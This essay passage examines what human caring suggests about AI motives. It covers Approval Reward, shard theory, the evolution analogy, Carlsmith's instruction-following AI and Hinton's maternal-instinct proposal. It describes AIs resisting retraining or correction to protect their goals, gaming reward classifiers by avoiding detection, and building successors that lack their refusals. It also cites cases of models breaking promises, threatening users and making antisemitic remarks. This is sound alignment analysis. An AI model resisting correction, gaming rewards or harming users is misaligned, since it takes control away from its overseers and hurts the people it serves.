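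In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes attributes this openness to Approval Reward, an innate response to other people's approval that he proposes humans have. Approval Reward makes people want to have the desires their friends would admire, which gives them no particular reason to keep their current ones. If their friends admire people who can change their minds, they will want to be able to change theirs.

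Byrnes expects an AI trained only to achieve goals to lack this response unless its designers build it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. Language models differ because they learn from human text and show some of the same openness. Critics say this openness is superficial or will break down as models become more capable, and Byrnes doesn't take a side.

One reader doubted that people are a good precedent even for AI with human-like motives, arguing that most people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them, while a much more intelligent system would. The same reader pointed out that people have no reason to protect some of their preferences. Someone who dislikes the smell in a passageway on the way to work will happily wear a mask that blocks it, because they only mind the smell when they notice it. If a chatbot's kindness is a similar reaction to the patient it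 is talking to, it has no reason to object to retraining. But if it is working to make the patient healthy a year from now, it has a reason to avoid any retraining that would make it stop.

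## What can be inferred from humans about AI caring?

Pessimists about AI caring point to psychopaths, who understand others without caring about them, while optimists point to parents, who devote years to someone far weaker than themselves. How strong this evidence is depends on what we infer from it.

The most modest inference from humans is about what is possible. A single psychopath proves that a mind can understand people without caring about them. A bolder inference is that a process similar to the one that leads people to care might work in an AI. The boldest is that perhaps most AIs will care about others to some extent, because most people do.

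### What the difference in reward weakens

Innate reward acts on people for life, but this makes little difference to what we can learn from them about what is possible for minds in general. However, people can't provide evidence that a network with no reward of its own can know what others want without caring about it, because every person has innate reward. That evidence has to come from language models, such as the late version of o3 that recalled what OpenAI's leaders wanted and broke its promise anyway.

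The difference may weaken inferences about some mechanisms of caring but not others. A nurse might be patient with a rude man because she imagines her late father's approval, and the thought is innately rewarding, as Byrnes proposes. An ordinary language model has nothing that could play the role of that reward. But the nurse might instead have learned long ago to value her patients' comfort, and consult that value when she decides what to do. A network with frozen weights could also consult a value it learned earlier.

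The inference about likelihood suffers most, and it would be shaky even if brains and language models got their rewards in the same way. Eight billion people look like an enormous sample, but they share one basic brain design. A formula called Laplace's rule of succession shows how much this matters. It starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely:

chance that the next trial succeeds = (successes so far + 1) / (trials so far + 2)

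Before any trials, the chance that a new kind of mind would care about others is 1/2. If every person counted as an independent trial and nearly all of them cared about others, the chance would be close to 1. If the human design counts as a single trial, the chance is only 2/3. The starting assumption is arbitrary, and this calculation assumes that the next trial resembles the earlier ones, which may not be true of an AI without innate reward.

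People's good behavior also depends on their surroundings. A shopkeeper who always gives the right change may be honest, or he may be afraid of losing customers. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the social norms and institutions that constrain people don't constrain AI systems. Being impressed by how well people follow human values is also somewhat circular, because we work out what those values are largely by watching what people do.

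### Shard theory

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope are mainly interested in how values form. In 2022 they argued that people are the only known general intelligences with values, so researchers should find out how those values form before speculating about designs nobody has built. AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI risk, describes their account, shard theory, as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

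According to shard theory, a person's values are sets of learned habits of thought that particular contexts trigger. Simple innate rewards helped to form these habits. When a baby tastes juice, for instance, her brain strengthens whatever led to it. At first she only grabs a juice pouch in front of her. Later she moves around to look for one, and eventually she can picture where it might be. By then a cluster of habits, called a shard, steers her toward juice.

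Supporters add that crude rewards can produce specific values, such as love for a particular sister. If so, developers might not need a perfect reward function either.

Shard theory holds that people care through habits that past reward formed. A man who drives through the night to see his sick sister, for example, is acting on what he has already learned. If this is right, people remain useful evidence about caring in a model whose rewards have stopped.

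Turner's favorite example is diamonds. Theorists had tried to work out how to design an AI that wants real diamonds rather than one that only wants its sensors to report them, but their proposals involved idealized machines that nobody could build. Turner pointed out that some people already want diamonds, so a process that produces this desire must exist. One reader objected that nobody values diamonds for their chemistry and that clever marketing had turned them into a status symbol.

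Another critic suggested that people treat each other decently partly because they have similar amounts of power. People treat animals much worse, and someone who had always been able to destroy any opponent might not be very considerate. Pope replied that nobody can tell whether a mechanism will work in a more powerful system without knowing what the mechanism is. The principles that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes, even though no bird can lift a ton.

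Pope finds it encouraging that people differ so much in how caring they are. Picking the most caring person out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of selection, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If so little selection makes a large difference, he argues, there should be room to go further. But picking the least caring person takes just as few bits, so the variation shows that the mechanism is adjustable, but not which way a developer would end up adjusting it.

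Byrnes also wants to learn from the human mechanism, but he thinks the particular innate rewards matter much more than shard theory suggests. Psychopaths who had ordinary childhoods are some evidence for this, since they presumably had much the same experiences as other children but differed innately. If Byrnes is right, training an AI with crude rewards and plenty of human contact could produce something like a psychopath.

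### Are developers the innate reward system?

Pope and Belrose think developers have a much easier job than parents. In a passage that Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they write that parents can't observe and modify a child's brain directly, and have to rely on setting an example and on rewards and punishments that suit the child's innate drives. Yet most people absorb the values of their culture and behave reasonably well. Developers can calculate how to change every weight in a network to make a good answer more likely, so they should be able to do better.

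This is the context for their sentence "we are the innate reward system". Belrose later explained that it just means developers update the AI's circuitry directly. In that sense, the claim is true, and it describes an advantage developers have over parents.

Byrnes doubts that parents have much lasting influence and attributes children's kindness to innate social drives. He finds the idea that adults shape children into kind people almost as absurd as the idea that adults give them four-chambered hearts. If he is right, we can infer little from the success of human upbringing about a network that starts without those drives.

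Pope and Belrose also find it reassuring that innate drives are fairly simple. Byrnes agrees that they are simple, and guesses that the drives related to compassion would take a few hundred lines of code. But he doesn't see how that helps when nobody knows what those lines are.

Byrnes's other objection is that reward models capture adults' preferences, not innate drives. This may be an advantage, because a patient asking a chatbot about her test results wants it to share an adult's idea of good care, and a newborn's drives wouldn't help her. Byrnes says he might agree that reward models capture adult preferences well if someone argued for that directly.

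Unlike a rater's judgments, innate reward lasts for life and, if Byrnes is right, responds to private thoughts. But developers can test copies of a model and then change the reward, which evolution can't do for anyone already alive.

Byrnes thinks this advantage would shrink if the AI kept learning, because each experiment would change the AI and make earlier results less reliable. Belrose answers that developers could test the learning too, by letting copies of the AI learn in different environments and comparing them. That would work best if the real environment resembled one of the tests, which would be hard to arrange for something like six months of running a company.

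### Will AIs have alien drives?

Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare AI training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception. As Carlsmith summarizes their book, they expect training to give AIs a messy mix of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards. They expect those drives to lead to catastrophe once an AI is powerful enough or in an unfamiliar enough situation.

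MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* offers some support. It emphasizes that automated processes "grow" modern AIs, rather than people designing them piece by piece. Its example is Grok, a chatbot that xAI instructed not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims. Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic remarks.

The objection about lifelong reward mostly doesn't apply to this argument. If evolution corresponds to training, an adult's innate reward is part of what the training produced. So Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that people receive reward throughout their lives and language models don't, and still say that selecting for one thing can produce a desire for another.

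Pope replies more directly that evolution could only change how people learn and what they find rewarding, not edit their desires. People came to like ice cream by eating it, because evolution had made sugar and fat rewarding. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't make them want it. Training adjusts a network's desires more directly, and Carlsmith adds that language models have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on.

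Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding bad actions, though he admits this isn't easy when the reward function is a network that nobody fully understands.

Byrnes disagrees with the evolution analogy for a different reason. Evolution shaped human desires in two steps. It built innate drives, and those drives then shaped what each person came to want. In the brain-like AI he expects, programmers would write the drives, leaving only the second step. He considers that an improvement, but still thinks nobody knows how to write a reward function that would stop the AI from trying to kill everyone.

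#### How strange are current models?

Carlsmith thinks people often weigh the evidence unfairly. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened users, many took it as a sign that alignment is hard. In his view, they should also count it as good news that such episodes are fairly rare. But he finds some models' written reasoning creepy, and thinks it plausible that their motives would look quite alien if we understood them.

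But the misbehavior he has seen mostly serves goals that people can recognize, such as finishing a task or surviving. He hasn't seen a model turn on people to pursue something bizarre. Grok's outburst fits this pattern, since antisemitism is a human vice.

Byrnes accepts that people are a reasonable guide to language models that imitate them, but in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* he argues that this won't last. If language models keep relying on imitation, he expects them to stay close to what people already know and be overtaken by a different kind of AI. If developers find a way to take them far beyond human knowledge, he thinks the method will have to involve pursuing goals, which would make the models ruthless by default.

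Language models' recent mathematical insights make Byrnes's first scenario harder to believe. If those insights came from training with rewards, Byrnes could reply that his second scenario has begun.

In the discussion under the essay, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and considers whether they could invent whole new sciences, as people have done since the Stone Age. Some process would have to select which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks only a process that pursues goals could do this reliably, and that over the centuries it would dilute whatever the models had learned from human text.

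A commenter pointed out that people in the same box would also pursue goals, but their social instincts would stop them from becoming ruthless. Models that had copied those instincts might also pursue goals without becoming ruthless. Byrnes doubts that the models could do what people would do in the box, because he thinks imitation can't give them a person's ability to keep learning.

The difference in reward matters a great deal in this example because every new child would be born with much the same innate drives, however strange the culture in the box became. The models' social motives would only be copied from text, and nothing would restore them if later learning wore them away. So people are weaker evidence about AIs that keep learning on their own for a long time than about a model whose weights stay frozen for a few months.

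### Do safe motives have to be human?

Carlsmith thinks AIs could have alien motives without causing disaster. He wrote his essay shortly before joining Anthropic and spoke only for himself. He distinguishes an AI that follows instructions safely from what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, which would run the future without accepting correction. A sovereign AI would need almost exactly the right values. People wouldn't meet that standard either, since few of us would trust even a kind neighbor with absolute power.

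An AI that follows instructions can have odder motives, as long as it refuses to do things like resist shutdown. Carlsmith compares it to an image classifier, which may be reliable enough for ordinary use even if it makes mistakes no person would, such as calling a gorilla a school bus after someone has subtly altered the image.

Someone who simply refuses to lie, rather than trying to minimize the number of lies in the world, won't tell a lie today even if it would save him from telling five next week. He will probably be safe to deal with even if his idea of honesty is slightly different from ours. But an AI determined to minimize dishonesty might want to control everyone who could tell a lie.

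Carlsmith recognizes that an AI with strong long-term goals could look for a harmful plan that its refusals don't cover. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* raises a related problem. Someone disgusted by picking up insects might happily build a robot to do it, and an AI that refuses to kill might likewise build a successor that doesn't share the refusal.

Byrnes thinks some motives would survive this. In his toy example, an AI that wants people to have power eventually might lock them up somewhere safe, take over the world and hand it to them later. An AI that wants people to stay in power the whole time couldn't do that, and it would have a reason to build successors with the same aim. He also notes that people feel responsible for what their creations do, so a good friend wouldn't build a robot to murder you.

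These motives don't have to resemble human compassion. But the stranger an AI's motives are, the harder it is to predict how they will apply in a new situation. Carlsmith would still consider it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have alien drives, and he hopes any such period would be short.

### Building in care

If lasting innate reward helps people keep caring, developers could try to give AI something similar. They could copy different parts of the human system.

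| Proposal | What it copies | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A reward function that stays active for the AI's whole life | Innate reward | What to reward |
| A learned value function that scores plans while the AI is in use | The learned values people consult before acting | Whether the scores are right in new situations |
| Maternal instincts | A drive to protect someone weaker | How to create the drive, whom it should protect and whether it would last |

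#### A reward function for life

Byrnes is looking for a reward function of this kind, but he thinks the obvious versions would fail. For example, if developers used a classifier trained on examples of good and bad behavior as the reward, he expects that a capable learner would learn not to get caught behaving badly.

He accepts that a current language model may just print "bean bean bean" if developers train it too much on such a reward. But he expects a more powerful learner that learned all its behavior from such a reward to find exploits much more useful to it and more dangerous to us.

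A reward that stays active for life isn't necessarily a good one. He thinks the AI researcher Yann LeCun's design for autonomous machine intelligence has an unsolved alignment problem, as does Silver and Sutton's plan.

#### A learned value function

People often feel uneasy about a plan before anything has gone wrong. Developers could give an AI something that does a similar job by keeping a trained value function running while people use the system, as AlphaGo does when it considers a move. This would supply the signal that, according to the objection to frozen models, they lack while thinking.

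But such a signal reflects whatever reward trained it. A health assistant trained on how often people open its app would give a low score to telling a worried man that he is fine and can stop checking. Byrnes also points out that value estimates are least reliable for plans unlike anything in training. In an AI that keeps learning, later reward can correct most of these errors, but the correction comes too late if the plan was to rewrite the AI's own reward function.

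#### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, wants AI to have maternal instincts. He told a conference in Las Vegas that intelligent AIs would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control (Fortune, 2025). He said that a baby controlling its mother is the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

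Mothers show that it is possible for a strong being to be devoted to a weak one. They are a less convincing example of the weak controlling the strong. A baby who screams at the sight of a needle gets vaccinated anyway, because its mother thinks she knows better. Many mothers would also put their own child ahead of a stranger's, so developers would have to decide whether the AI's "child" was its user, the company that owned it or everyone.

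According to Entrepreneur, Hinton said he didn't know how to create maternal instincts in AI technically. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* describes his proposal as training AI to develop them, instead of forcing it to be an executive assistant. If training put the instinct into a model's weights and the weights were then frozen, the model would have a learned disposition to protect people, like the one maternal drives produce, but it would lack the drives themselves because it would have no lasting innate reward.

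Hinton also argues that the instinct would last. Fortune quotes him as saying that most caring AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of it, because they wouldn't want us to die. Like the reasoning about an AI that wants to cure cancer, this argument applies equally to a faulty instinct, so an overprotective AI would have a reason to resist correction.

By October 2026, Hinton was publicly questioning whether a protective drive would last in systems that can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), which covers the same talk in Tenerife, opens with the question of whether AI is like a tiger cub that will grow up and devour its owners.

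On the worst nights, a human mother might be tempted to turn down her response to her baby's crying until morning. Her baby is safer because she can't rewrite her hypothalamus to do this. An AI that could edit its own code could turn down its caring response at any time.
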